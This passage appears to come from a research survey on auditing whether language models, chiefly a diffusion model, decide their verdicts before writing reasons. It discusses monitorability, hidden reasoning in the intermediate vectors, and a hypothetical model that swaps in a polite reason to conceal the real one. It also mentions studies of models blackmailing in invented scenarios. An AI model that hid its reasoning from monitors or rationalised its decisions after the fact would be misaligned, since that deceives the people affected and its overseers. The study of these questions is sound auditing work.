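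Replacing a model's reasoning with coherent text from another case avoids the need for random tokens. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports on 396 pairs in which a model received the prompt from one decision and the opening part of its reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. When forced to choose immediately, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the prompt's original action. With 90 per cent of the borrowed reasoning in place, the model's top choice matched that reasoning's original action in 68.9 per cent of the pairs, compared with 98.5 per cent in 396 control pairs where the prompt and the reasoning had led to the same action.

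Even fluent text can differ from what the model would have written at that point. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage several models from blackmail and whistleblowing in invented scenarios by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. These sentences, which were written by hand, by other models or by the same model in a different run, had little effect on the final decision. Resampling the model's own next sentence until it expressed the desired thought had a much larger effect, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the behaviour entirely. Inserting text from elsewhere can therefore make reasons look less influential than they are, while inserting random tokens may have the opposite effect.

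A diffusion model can also write the alternative reasons itself. The auditor masks the justification, keeps the verdict position closed, and has the model rewrite the reasons several times with different random draws. The auditor then replaces the original reasons with versions that argue for the other side. This works only if the model sometimes produces such versions, and a model that never does may have a predetermined verdict.

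### A planted error that the model should ignore

If the auditor replaces "91 is 7 times 13" with "91 has no divisors", a model that can factor 91 should still answer that 91 is not prime. The unchanged verdict would look as if the reasons had no effect on it, although the model may have processed the false reason and rejected it.

Jia and Mu (2026) separate these cases in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a left-to-right model, planted an error in one reasoning step, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. Another language model classified the 21,238 continuations. In a silent bypass, the model continues correctly without mentioning the error. In a self-correction, it points out the error, and in error propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer.

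| Task | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The planted errors in school mathematics were changed numbers and operations, while the others were false statements, so the rows differ in type of error as well as difficulty. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the types of error. False statements in school mathematics propagated 6.5 per cent of the time, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic propagated 64.5 per cent of the time. Difficulty had much more influence than the type of error, which agrees with the pattern in DiffusionGemma.

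The distinction between bypass and self-correction is less reliable. Among the continuations that avoided the error, the share classified as silent bypasses ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on the instructions to the classifying model. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether an error had propagated, so an auditor can rely on that distinction. But the auditor should read the continuations that avoided the error before deciding that the model ignored its reasons.

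In a diffusion model, the auditor also has to leave some positions in the justification free for the model to fill. If every word is held fixed, the model has nowhere to write a correction, and the auditor can't tell whether it rejected an error or ignored it.

Some questions allow a test that doesn't add an error to the reasons. In the loan case, replacing a sentence about the applicant's steady income with an equally true one about the small debt gives the model nothing to correct. If the approval rate changes, the choice of reasons affects the verdict. If the rate stays the same, the choice apparently has no effect, and error correction can't explain why.

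### Answers left in the reasoning

A pinned justification may state the verdict outright. The model can then copy it, and a test that removes or alters that statement will appear to show that the verdict depends on the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrates this with school mathematics problems whose worked solutions end in a line such as "The answer is 24".

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions and corrupted one third of the steps at a time. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97 to 21 per cent, while corrupting either of the others did not lower it. Most of that drop seems to have come from the answer line rather than from the reasoning near the end. When Garcia removed only the answer line from 300 such solutions, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points instead of 76.

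Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each cell. The figures are the percentages of problems that Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100 | 40 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95 | 2 |

When the correct answer line was left in place, corrupting the reasoning lowered the score by only 5 points. A wrong answer line lowered it far more, even after flawless reasoning. Larger models followed the wrong answer less often. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time on one set of problems, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30 per cent of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1 per cent.

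The smaller models did not necessarily have their answers ready before they reasoned. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after its first reasoning step and asked for the answer, the model could give fewer than 4 per cent of the answers it eventually got right. It needed the steps to work out the answer, but when given a finished solution to read, it mostly copied the last line. A test on finished reasoning can therefore mislead us about how the model used that reasoning while writing it.

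The same problem affects the evidence from other models. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* compares the effects of corrupting numbers before and after the step where gpt-oss-20b's answer becomes nearly certain. With 20 per cent corruption, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when the damage came before that step and 95 per cent when it came after. The comparison is useful because both cases involve the same kind of damage, but damage after the step leaves the earlier reasoning intact, and the model may copy its answer from there. In DiffusionGemma, the working for a hard sum will often contain the total, so some of the high susceptibility on hard problems may come from copying too. Devasier's masking of verdict words reduces this risk, though it left "hoax" and "satire" unmasked.

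Garcia recommends three checks before anyone interprets a corruption test:

1. Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model does as well as before, the test can't show which parts of the reasoning it needs.
2. Find every place where the reasoning states the answer, and repeat the test with those words removed or replaced by neutral ones.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and check whether the sensitive part moves when the answer text does.

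The replacement words also need testing. When Garcia replaced the answer line with "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B gave the negative of the right number in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence avoided most of these errors.

All of Garcia's models write from left to right, and the position of the answer text strongly affected how often they followed it. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when it was the last line of the solution, but only 2 per cent of the time when it was in a header before the question. In a diffusion model, text after the verdict position could reveal the answer as easily as text before it. The auditor should therefore search the whole canvas for answer text, including any summary after the verdict.

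## Reading a verdict inside the denoising steps

When DiffusionGemma finishes a reply, the user sees only the last state of the canvas. The sampler discards the words it overwrote and the vectors that carried each position's candidates from one denoising step to the next. An auditor who saves this material might find that "true" was nearly as likely as "false" until late in the run, or that the model used a reason and then replaced it. This only works if people can interpret the vectors. Engels and colleagues investigated whether they can in Google DeepMind's June 2026 audit of the model.

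Variable transparency means that people can understand a snapshot of the model's state, while algorithmic transparency means that they can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. An auditor needs only variable transparency to see "false" among the candidates at step 2. Showing that the model then wrote its reasons to fit "false" takes algorithmic transparency, which is harder to get because every position can influence every other one at each step.

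### The longest computation without a readable stage

A left-to-right model can do only a limited number of consecutive calculations before it has to output a token. If a problem takes more, the model has to write down intermediate results, where people can read them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through a readable stage.

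Calculations that can run side by side count only once. To add eight numbers, a circuit can add four pairs, then pair up the four results, then add the last two. That is seven additions but a depth of 3. The researchers break the whole model down into small operations like these, decide which values people can read, and calculate

$$D = \max_{u}\ \text{depth}(f_u)$$

Here $u$ is any readable value, and $f_u$ computes it from earlier readable values. The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model, so the researchers report upper bounds based on the model's code.

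In Gemma 4, people can read every token, so the longest unreadable stretch of computation is a single pass through the network. In DiffusionGemma, the length of the longest unreadable stretch depends on whether the model's vectors count as readable.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, the version DiffusionGemma came from | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can't read the vectors | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
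| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

If the vectors are unreadable, all the denoising steps for a canvas form one long hidden computation. The 28.6-fold figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, so the depth in ordinary use may be about a third of that. The figure measures how much hidden reasoning a model has room for, and a model may use very little of that room.

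### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

To find out whether the vectors carry anything besides a few candidate words, Engels and colleagues removed everything else. At each position and step, they kept the probability $p(v)$ of every token that had at least 3 per cent, and spread what was left evenly over the other tokens:

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} p(v) & \text{if } p(v) \ge 0.03 \\ r/m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

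Here $m$ is the number of tokens below the threshold and $r$ is their total probability. Suppose the probabilities at a position are 60 per cent for "false", 30 per cent for "true", 4 per cent for "no" and 6 per cent scattered over the rest of the vocabulary. The three words keep their probabilities, but the vector no longer shows which of the other tokens the model slightly preferred. No position can have more than 33 candidates above the threshold, so an auditor could store them all.

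With this restriction, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Keeping the top eight candidates at each position also worked. These results are the main evidence for the 1.1-fold figure, because they suggest that a short list of words can replace the vector without losing information the model needs.

Scores tended to fall when the lists were shorter. The researchers who measured susceptibility in August 2026 found that the sampler caused most of this drop, since the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token. They allowed 96 steps instead of 48, raised the temperatures and cut the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02. The model then did well with only the top candidate at each position. These results are all averages over benchmarks, so a lower-ranked candidate could still matter in a particular reply.

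A list of words is also of little use unless the words mean what they seem to mean, so Engels and colleagues checked the candidates on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They counted a candidate as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, the final token at its own position or at one up to ten positions away. Even in the first steps, more than 85 per cent of the candidates above the 3 per cent threshold met this test. Most of these candidates were therefore guesses at the final text.

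The top-eight lists had many more unexplained tokens, especially in later steps. By then the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven are noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden reasoning in the unexplained tokens.

These categories are broad for an auditor's purposes. "True" and "false" occur in similar contexts, so the check might well count a rival verdict as a guess at the final one. Common words such as "the" will often match something within ten positions by chance. The 85 per cent figure is good evidence that most of the time the model isn't passing itself coded messages, but an auditor still has to look at the candidates for the verdict itself.

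Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two grounds for treating a stage as readable: people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and training pushed it to resemble human text without strong incentives to do anything else. DiffusionGemma's second stage of training included reinforcement learning, which weakens the second ground somewhat. Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors much harder to read.

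### Monitoring the finished replies

Engels and colleagues also compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on how well a monitor can infer from a finished reply what influenced it. In some tests, they added a hint to a question, and the monitor had to detect the hint's effect on the reasoning. In others, every solution required one of a few known theorems, and the monitor had to find evidence of one. The two models were about equally easy to monitor.

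The comparison covers six of the twelve data sets. Engels and colleagues left out five because at least one model's behavior hardly changed with the prompt, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder, so its result may understate how readable its reasoning is.

A bigger problem is that the replies ran over many canvases, and at that scale DiffusionGemma works much like a left-to-right model. Engels and colleagues say the model could be much harder to monitor when the whole reply fits into a single canvas, and they suggest testing it with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning. They also gave their monitors only the finished text and did not test whether seeing the intermediate candidates would help.

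### A digit that disappears

The number sequence with "Gold" shows what a monitor can miss if it reads only the finished text. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, each term from the third on is the sum of the two before it. If the model has to write "Gold" in place of a 3 at the end of any number, the reply should read 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model has to add 8 and 13 to get 21, but 13 doesn't appear in the reply.

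In its successful runs, DiffusionGemma often kept the 3 on the canvas until the later terms were stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a left-to-right model, can't do the task without a chain of thought. Engels and colleagues describe the digit as causally necessary for the later terms. The order of events supports this, but they don't report changing the digit to see whether the later terms change. An auditor could run a similar test by forcing "Gold" onto the canvas early and checking whether the sums go wrong.

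A justification could change in the same way. The loan model might fill in "large debt", settle on a refusal, and then replace the phrase with a more polite reason. The applicant would read a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal, while the saved canvases would still contain "large debt", which may have caused it. Engels and colleagues report no case like this. Their example includes an instruction to replace the digit, so it shows that the model can use a word and then remove it, but not that it does so to hide its reasons.

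Under their standard rules, LLaDA and Dream can't replace a word in this way, and guesses rejected in one step don't carry over to the next. The finished text therefore contains every word that influenced a later step, and the auditor needs the trace only to see the order in which the words were fixed.

### Rival versions of a sentence

DiffusionGemma's vectors can also hold parts of two sentences at once, which Engels and colleagues call sequence smearing. In the run about square numbers, while the model was split between one-digit and two-digit answers, each later position had candidates from both versions of the sentence. This mix disappeared once the model chose a one-digit answer.

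It can be hard to tell which candidates belong together, because each vector describes only its own position. Suppose the loan model gives "steady" and "large" 50 per cent each at one position, and "income" and "debt" 50 per cent each at the next. The model may be weighing "steady income" against "large debt", but the same figures would fit "steady debt" and "large income". The auditor could pin "steady" and check whether "income" becomes more likely in the next step.

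Engels and colleagues saw competing versions that differed in spacing, but found no convincing case of two sentences with quite different meanings. The August researchers found something closer to such a case when they asked for a sentence that reads the same backwards word by word. For the first few steps the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", while the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from about zero until that phrase replaced it. The researchers could prevent the switch by removing the probability of the emerging phrase partway through.

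The first sentence isn't a palindrome, since its second word is "leaves" and its second-to-last is "fall", but the second sentence is. The model was therefore correcting a mistake, and the correction depended on candidates that were not yet on the canvas. An auditor who saved only the canvas would have seen a wrong answer with no alternatives, then a sudden change.

The same researchers showed that a candidate can affect the answer without ever being the most probable one. They asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally wrote G and J. Partway through a run, they raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G the most probable. One step later, the most probable answer had changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

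They then raised several letters at once, and the probabilities of the matching answers rose together more often than chance would explain. The method didn't work for multiplication or absolute value. Moving a fixed distance along the alphabet may be unusually easy to do for many letters at once, and the researchers had to search for tasks in which lower-ranked candidates mattered. These tasks are therefore exceptions to the benchmark results, but they are a good reason to save more than the top candidate for the words a verdict depends on.

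### Tools from left-to-right models

The candidates show each step's output. To see what happens inside a step, an auditor needs tools that read or change the network's activations. Researchers developed most of these tools for left-to-right models, but several also work on diffusion models.

The August researchers trained probes on Gemma 4 to recognise 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, and applied them to DiffusionGemma. The probes mostly kept their accuracy, even though the two models' activations grew less alike in the deeper layers. DiffusionGemma began as Gemma 4, so this is weak evidence that probes would transfer to a model like LLaDA, which was not built from a left-to-right model. Recognising clickbait is also easier than predicting a verdict, because the model has already read the text.

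In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde came closer to reading a verdict. They trained a separate probe for each of LLaDA's 64 denoising steps to predict whether its answer to a school mathematics problem would be right. The probes averaged 63.9 per cent accuracy in the first half of the run and reached 83.5 per cent at the last step. LLaDA solved only 39.7 per cent of the problems, so if the probes' test problems had a similar mix, always predicting "wrong" would score about 60 per cent, nearly as well as the early probes. The paper instead compares the probes with 50 per cent for guessing and concludes that the information appears early. Probes trained to predict the numerical answer itself did worse at every step than guessing the average would have.

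A successful probe may be detecting how far the run has progressed rather than the verdict. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small masked models with up to three layers and found that a probe at a single position could detect what share of the whole text was still masked. If "no" verdicts tend to settle late, a probe trained on a mixture of steps could use that share to predict "no" without detecting the verdict itself. Training one probe per step, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, largely removes the problem.

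The probe may also pick up the verdict only when the model is about to write it. In left-to-right models, Han and colleagues predicted the final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but with 86 per cent accuracy one token before. For a diffusion model, the auditor would plot the probe's accuracy against the number of steps left until the verdict settles. A sharp rise just before that point would be weak evidence of a plan.

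Steering directions also transfer from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. The August researchers computed directions for 11 concepts, including happiness, from Gemma 4's activations. They added each direction to DiffusionGemma's activations while it completed a neutral prompt, and subtracted it in a second run. A judge who didn't know which output was which could usually pick out the one with the direction added.

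In a diffusion model, the auditor also has to choose when to steer. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used sparse autoencoders to track topic, sentiment and style features in four diffusion models. In MDLM, a small masked model, the topic features reached half their eventual growth after 2 per cent of the run, and the sentiment features after 23 per cent. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the run. Steering hardest while a property was forming controlled it with less damage to the text than steering equally at every step. So if steering fails to change a verdict, the auditor may have started too late.

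A verdict can form at a different point in denoising than topic or sentiment, so the auditor has to measure its timing directly. Dream's answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions settled almost at once when Yeom and colleagues reserved a slot for them, though its topic and sentiment features grew only near the end of a run.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA and compared them with autoencoders for similar left-to-right models. They scored steering by how strongly the intended concept appeared, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream's best score was 0.38 and Qwen 2.5's was −0.02. In the next-deepest layer they tested, Dream scored 0.24 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.15. Part of Dream's advantage may come from steering it again at every denoising step.

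Autoencoders trained on Dream's base version also worked on its instruction-tuned version, except in the deepest layer, where steering worked best. An auditor would probably need to train a new autoencoder for that layer. Wang and colleagues also found that when Dream filled in the words it was surest of first, the features in its deeper layers kept changing after a word was fixed. A reading taken at the word "false" late in a run may therefore reflect reasons Dream filled in too late to affect that word.

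The two remaining tools translate activations into words. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to activations from earlier layers. Engels and colleagues had trouble getting it to work inside DiffusionGemma's passes, although it worked on the vectors between steps. The Jacobian lens first adjusts for what the later layers usually do. Researchers measure how small changes in the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ affect the last layer, average this over many texts to get a matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$, and calculate

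$$\text{word scores} = W\,\bar{J}_\ell\,h$$

where $W$ is the output layer. The August researchers found that a lens fitted to Gemma 4 largely worked on DiffusionGemma, and the reverse. On a poem, the lens showed the rhyme word a line in advance in both models. It also sometimes showed a word at a position before the one where the word stood, which is possible because DiffusionGemma reads the canvas in both directions.

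### What the recorded steps leave out

The first recorded predictions come from a full pass through the network, which allows slightly more sequential computation than Gemma 4 has for one token. A verdict can form within that pass. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how its masked models could use undecided positions for this purpose. While the network predicts one token, it also computes predictions for all the other undecided positions, and its activations there can help it predict that token. In a Sudoku, for example, plausible values for the other empty cells help to determine the next one.

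In step 1 of the bat reply, information about eyesight could have affected "false" in this way before any word of the reason had settled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. A readable snapshot shows part of a computation's state but doesn't explain the computation.

A verdict can also form while the model reads the prompt, before the first denoising step. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that in left-to-right models, activations at the end of a programming prompt predict whether the code will pass its tests. Prompt length also predicted this better than chance, but the activations still improved the prediction after the researchers controlled for length. An auditor could probe for the verdict at the end of the prompt in DiffusionGemma, but would have to rule out that the probe was detecting only a leaning,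 as with the probes that Cox and colleagues used.

In a longer reply, a plan can pass from one canvas to the next. According to Google, the model reads each finished canvas once, from left to right, and adds the resulting activations to those stored for the prompt. The next canvas starts with empty vectors, so a different verdict that the model dropped while writing the first canvas can reach the second only through the finished text. But the activations stored for that text may contain information that its words don't express, much as Gemma-3-27B stored information about a coming rhyme in its activations at the newline.

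Engels and colleagues restricted only the vectors between denoising steps, so their test didn't limit what activations could carry from one canvas to the next. To check for a plan, an auditor could copy the activations from the end of one finished canvas into a run with a different verdict, as Ma and Rui did with couplets. If the next canvas contained the first run's verdict while the visible text stayed the same, the activations must have carried it.

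## What the finished text can reveal

A rejected loan applicant may have only the bank's letter to show an auditor, who then has no record of how the model wrote it and can't rerun the model. An ideal model would write the same letters with the same frequencies whether it wrote the verdict or the reasons first, so any signs of a planned verdict have to come from the ways real models differ from this ideal. Researchers can look for such signs in texts they produced by giving a model the answer and asking it for the reasons.

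### Reasons written toward a known answer

Developers produce such texts in bulk as training material. In STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and three colleagues published in 2022, a model first tried each problem. When it failed, the researchers gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, with the hints removed, and repeated the cycle.

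Some newer methods give one copy of a model a solution and train a second copy, which isn't given the solution, to match the first copy's predictions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that giving the first copy only the final answer produced about a third of the improvement that a full solution did. A full solution to a different problem helped as much as the final answer alone. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning written from a known answer can be worse training material even when the answer is correct.

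One reason may be that such reasoning contains less doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. They counted how often ten words that signal uncertainty appeared, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column is calculated from their averages.

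| What the model saw | Correct | Length in tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| The same solution without the chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |

Most of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the shorter text, though the rate also fell by two thirds. The last row is more relevant to an auditor who has only the final write-up. The model was right far more often than before, yet it expressed doubt at almost the same rate. Hesitation in a text is therefore weak evidence that the model was still looking for the answer.

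A model can also lean towards an answer that nobody has given it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured how strongly Mistral-7B favoured one option on commonsense questions before it wrote any reasoning. When the model strongly favoured one option, it tended to write less, concentrate on the option it chose, give fewer reasons against the others and state its conclusion explicitly. These are plausible signs of a justification written for an answer already chosen. But the correlations come from averages over groups of questions, which hide the variation between individual texts. An easy question would also produce a strong favourite and a short, one-sided explanation.

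### Measuring the pull of the answer

The most detailed study of such texts is *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and a finished answer, then writes the reasoning that supposedly led from one to the other. The researchers took questions that people had asked chatbots, had the large model Qwen3-Max prepare polished answers, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write the reasoning. They measured the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways.

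The **wording** measure is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

**Uncertainty.** This measure compares how unsure a model is about the next word of the reasoning $R$ with and without the answer $V$ in view. If $H$ is the entropy of its prediction and $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning before word $t$, the score is

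$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[H(Q, R_{<t}) - H(Q, V, R_{<t})\right]$$

To save computation, the researchers sampled this difference at five points in each text.

**Probability.** This measure runs in the opposite direction and asks how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the score is

$$\frac{\ell(V \mid Q, R) - \ell(V \mid Q)}{-\ell(V \mid Q)}$$

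If the answer has 2 bits of surprise per token without the reasoning and 1.8 bits with it, the reasoning reduces the surprise by 10%, and the score is 0.1.

The table shows the results on a common scale. For uncertainty and probability, 0 is the average for reasoning written without the answer, and 50 is the median of the four methods' averages.

| Instruction to the model | Wording | Uncertainty | Probability |
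|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made the wording slightly less revealing but increased the answer's influence on the model's word-by-word predictions. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, but they didn't test this inside the model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the influence rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction and to 50.4 with the threats, so the effect may not be general.

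The researchers' own remedy worked better. The model first wrote an outline of steps such as "calculate the ratio", with no results in it, and then wrote the reasoning from the outline. All three scores fell. On the original scale, the uncertainty score was 2.3 for reasoning written without the answer, 31.5 with the default instruction and 22.8 with an outline. But the model still had the answer at both stages, so the reasoning was as post-hoc as before. The remedy makes the reasoning depend less on the answer, but it also shows that a text's score can fall even when the answer still comes before the reasoning.

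The outlines did produce better training material. On a test of open-ended questions, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on the default reasoning, 56.3 after training on reasoning from outlines, and 59.5 when a specially trained model wrote the outlines and reasoning. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B solved 70.0 per cent of problems before any of this training, 33.3 per cent after training on the default reasoning, and 40.0 and 44.2 per cent after training on the two outline versions. The better outline version therefore recovered less than a third of the loss. Some of that loss probably comes from the training questions, which included little competition mathematics.

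An auditor would also want to classify individual texts. Peng and colleagues call a text authentic reasoning if it scores below 50 on both uncertainty and probability, and 38.0 per cent of the default texts met this standard. The standard is lenient, because its cut-off for uncertainty is about 33 on the original scale, which is above the average for default texts and far above the 2.3 for reasoning written without the answer.

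An earlier score was based only on how the model's uncertainty rose and fell from step to step. It was dropped because it largely tracked length. Among texts written under the same instruction, longer ones tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

### Comparing two likelihoods

An auditor who has the question, the reasons and the verdict can use an open model to ask how much easier the reasons are to predict once the verdict is known:

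$$D = \log_2 p(R \mid Q, V) - \log_2 p(R \mid Q)$$

The model that scores the text can be different from the one that wrote it. It adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the reasons, first with the verdict in its prompt and then without it.

In the invented loan model from earlier, for example, 50 per cent of all replies for the applicant with a small debt cited income, but 75 per cent of approvals did. A reply is therefore one and a half times as likely to cite income once the verdict is known to be approval, so $D$ for an approval that cites income is $\log_2(0.75/0.50)$, or about 0.58 bits.

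It is tempting to read a high value as a sign that the model wrote the reasons to fit the verdict. But Bayes' rule gives the same quantity another form:

$$D = \log_2 p(V \mid Q, R) - \log_2 p(V \mid Q)$$

In the loan example, citing income raises the chance of approval from 0.6 to 0.9, again a factor of 1.5. So $D$ also measures how strongly the reasons support the verdict, and good reasons should support it strongly.

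Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime and answers "no" half the time. The correct reason, "91 is 7 times 13", appears in 10 per cent of all replies and always leads to "no", so it appears in 20 per cent of the "no" replies, and $D$ is 1 bit. A false reason, "91 is 3 times 31", appears in 2 per cent of all replies, also always with "no", so it appears in 4 per cent of the "no" replies, and $D$ is again 1 bit. Both reasons reach the highest value possible for this answer, because the probability of "no" can't rise above 1.

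The comparison can even make the wrong model look more suspicious. Model A took account of the applicant's debt, changing its approval rate when the debt was large, while model B ignored it. Yet for an approval that cites income, $D$ is $\log_2(0.60/0.20)$, or 1.58 bits, for model A, and only $\log_2(0.90/0.56)$, or 0.68 bits, for model B.

Real models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a text written from a known verdict may still score differently from one written by reasoning toward that verdict. To find out, the auditor needs control explanations of similar length that answer the same question, reach the same verdict, and are known to have been written before it. If the controls score about as high as the suspect text, the score is not evidence of a planned conclusion.

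The low baseline in Peng and colleagues' study isn't a matched control in this sense. They appear to have scored the reasoning written without the answer against Qwen3-Max's prepared answer, not against the answer that this reasoning would have led to. That probably makes the gap between 2.3 and 31.5 larger than it would be in a fair comparison. Their answers were also whole replies, which give a model many more details to copy into its reasoning than a one-word verdict such as "refuse" would.

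### Deciding before explaining

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found that models controlling cars and robots made better decisions when they gave their answer first, so an auditor could not treat a poor record as a warning that such a model had done so. They trained some models to reason first ("think-then-act") and others to give the action first ("decide-then-explain"). In the driving task, the models chose a direction in a car park from camera images, and the score combined missed and mistaken choices.

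| Task | No reasoning | Think-then-act | Decide-then-explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | 73.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Robot handling tasks completed | 62.0% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

The models trained in the two orders differ in more than writing order, so a driving model trained on an equal mixture of both gives a better comparison. It scored 71.7 when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it decided first. Two video models with no extra training also did better on all three tests when the prompt asked for the answer first, by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

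Lin and colleagues argue that a capable model can read the decision from the image, and that written reasoning adds a chance of error. Devasier similarly found that LLaDA got worse at fact-checking when it had to write its justification first. But a weaker driving model improved from 63.7 to 68.9 by reasoning first. For a stronger one, shorter and more relevant reasoning raised the think-then-act score to 73.9, so much of the disadvantage came from poor reasoning rather than the order.

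Reasoning placed first had a large effect on the score. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed text recommending a right turn, the score fell from 72.1 to 11.8. When they kept the model's own description of the scene and only swapped directions such as left and right, it fell to 16.8. Both altered texts stated the decision outright, so the model may simply have copied it, as Garcia's models copied a final answer line.

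The training examples are the most discouraging part of the study for an auditor who has only the text, because the same sentences about exit signs and permitted turns were used as explanations both before and after the action. A model trained on them would probably learn to give similar explanations in either order. Developers also have a practical reason to put the decision first, since a car can act on a driving command of about 3 tokens without waiting for an explanation of about 130.

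### Can people or other models tell?

People find it hard to tell from a reasoning text how a model produced it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compares, sentence by sentence, how readers interpret such a text with how the model used it. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), which cites this work, readers fail to identify which parts of the text influenced others. Convincing reasons are little help either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to experiments in which people gave persuasive reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

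Language models do somewhat better as readers, at least by one standard. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,000 reasoning texts from four models. Two experts labelled each text as faithful or unfaithful, and they attributed about 42 per cent of the unfaithful ones to post-hoc reasoning. The researchers then tested eleven automatic detectors using the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect detector and would be 50 for one that found half of the unfaithful texts and was right about half of the texts it flagged.

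A language model that judged the whole text generally did best. It scored 68 to 79 on texts by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 35 to 44 for random guessing. On texts by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 42 to 55, compared with 14 to 35 for guessing. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more plausible explanations, which makes flaws harder to spot.

The experts didn't know whether the models had settled on their answers before their reasons, so they looked for visible signs, such as a text that explains only the chosen option. A judge that looks for the same signs will agree with the experts even when the signs are misleading. These scores therefore measure agreement with the experts and may overstate how well the judge detects planned conclusions.

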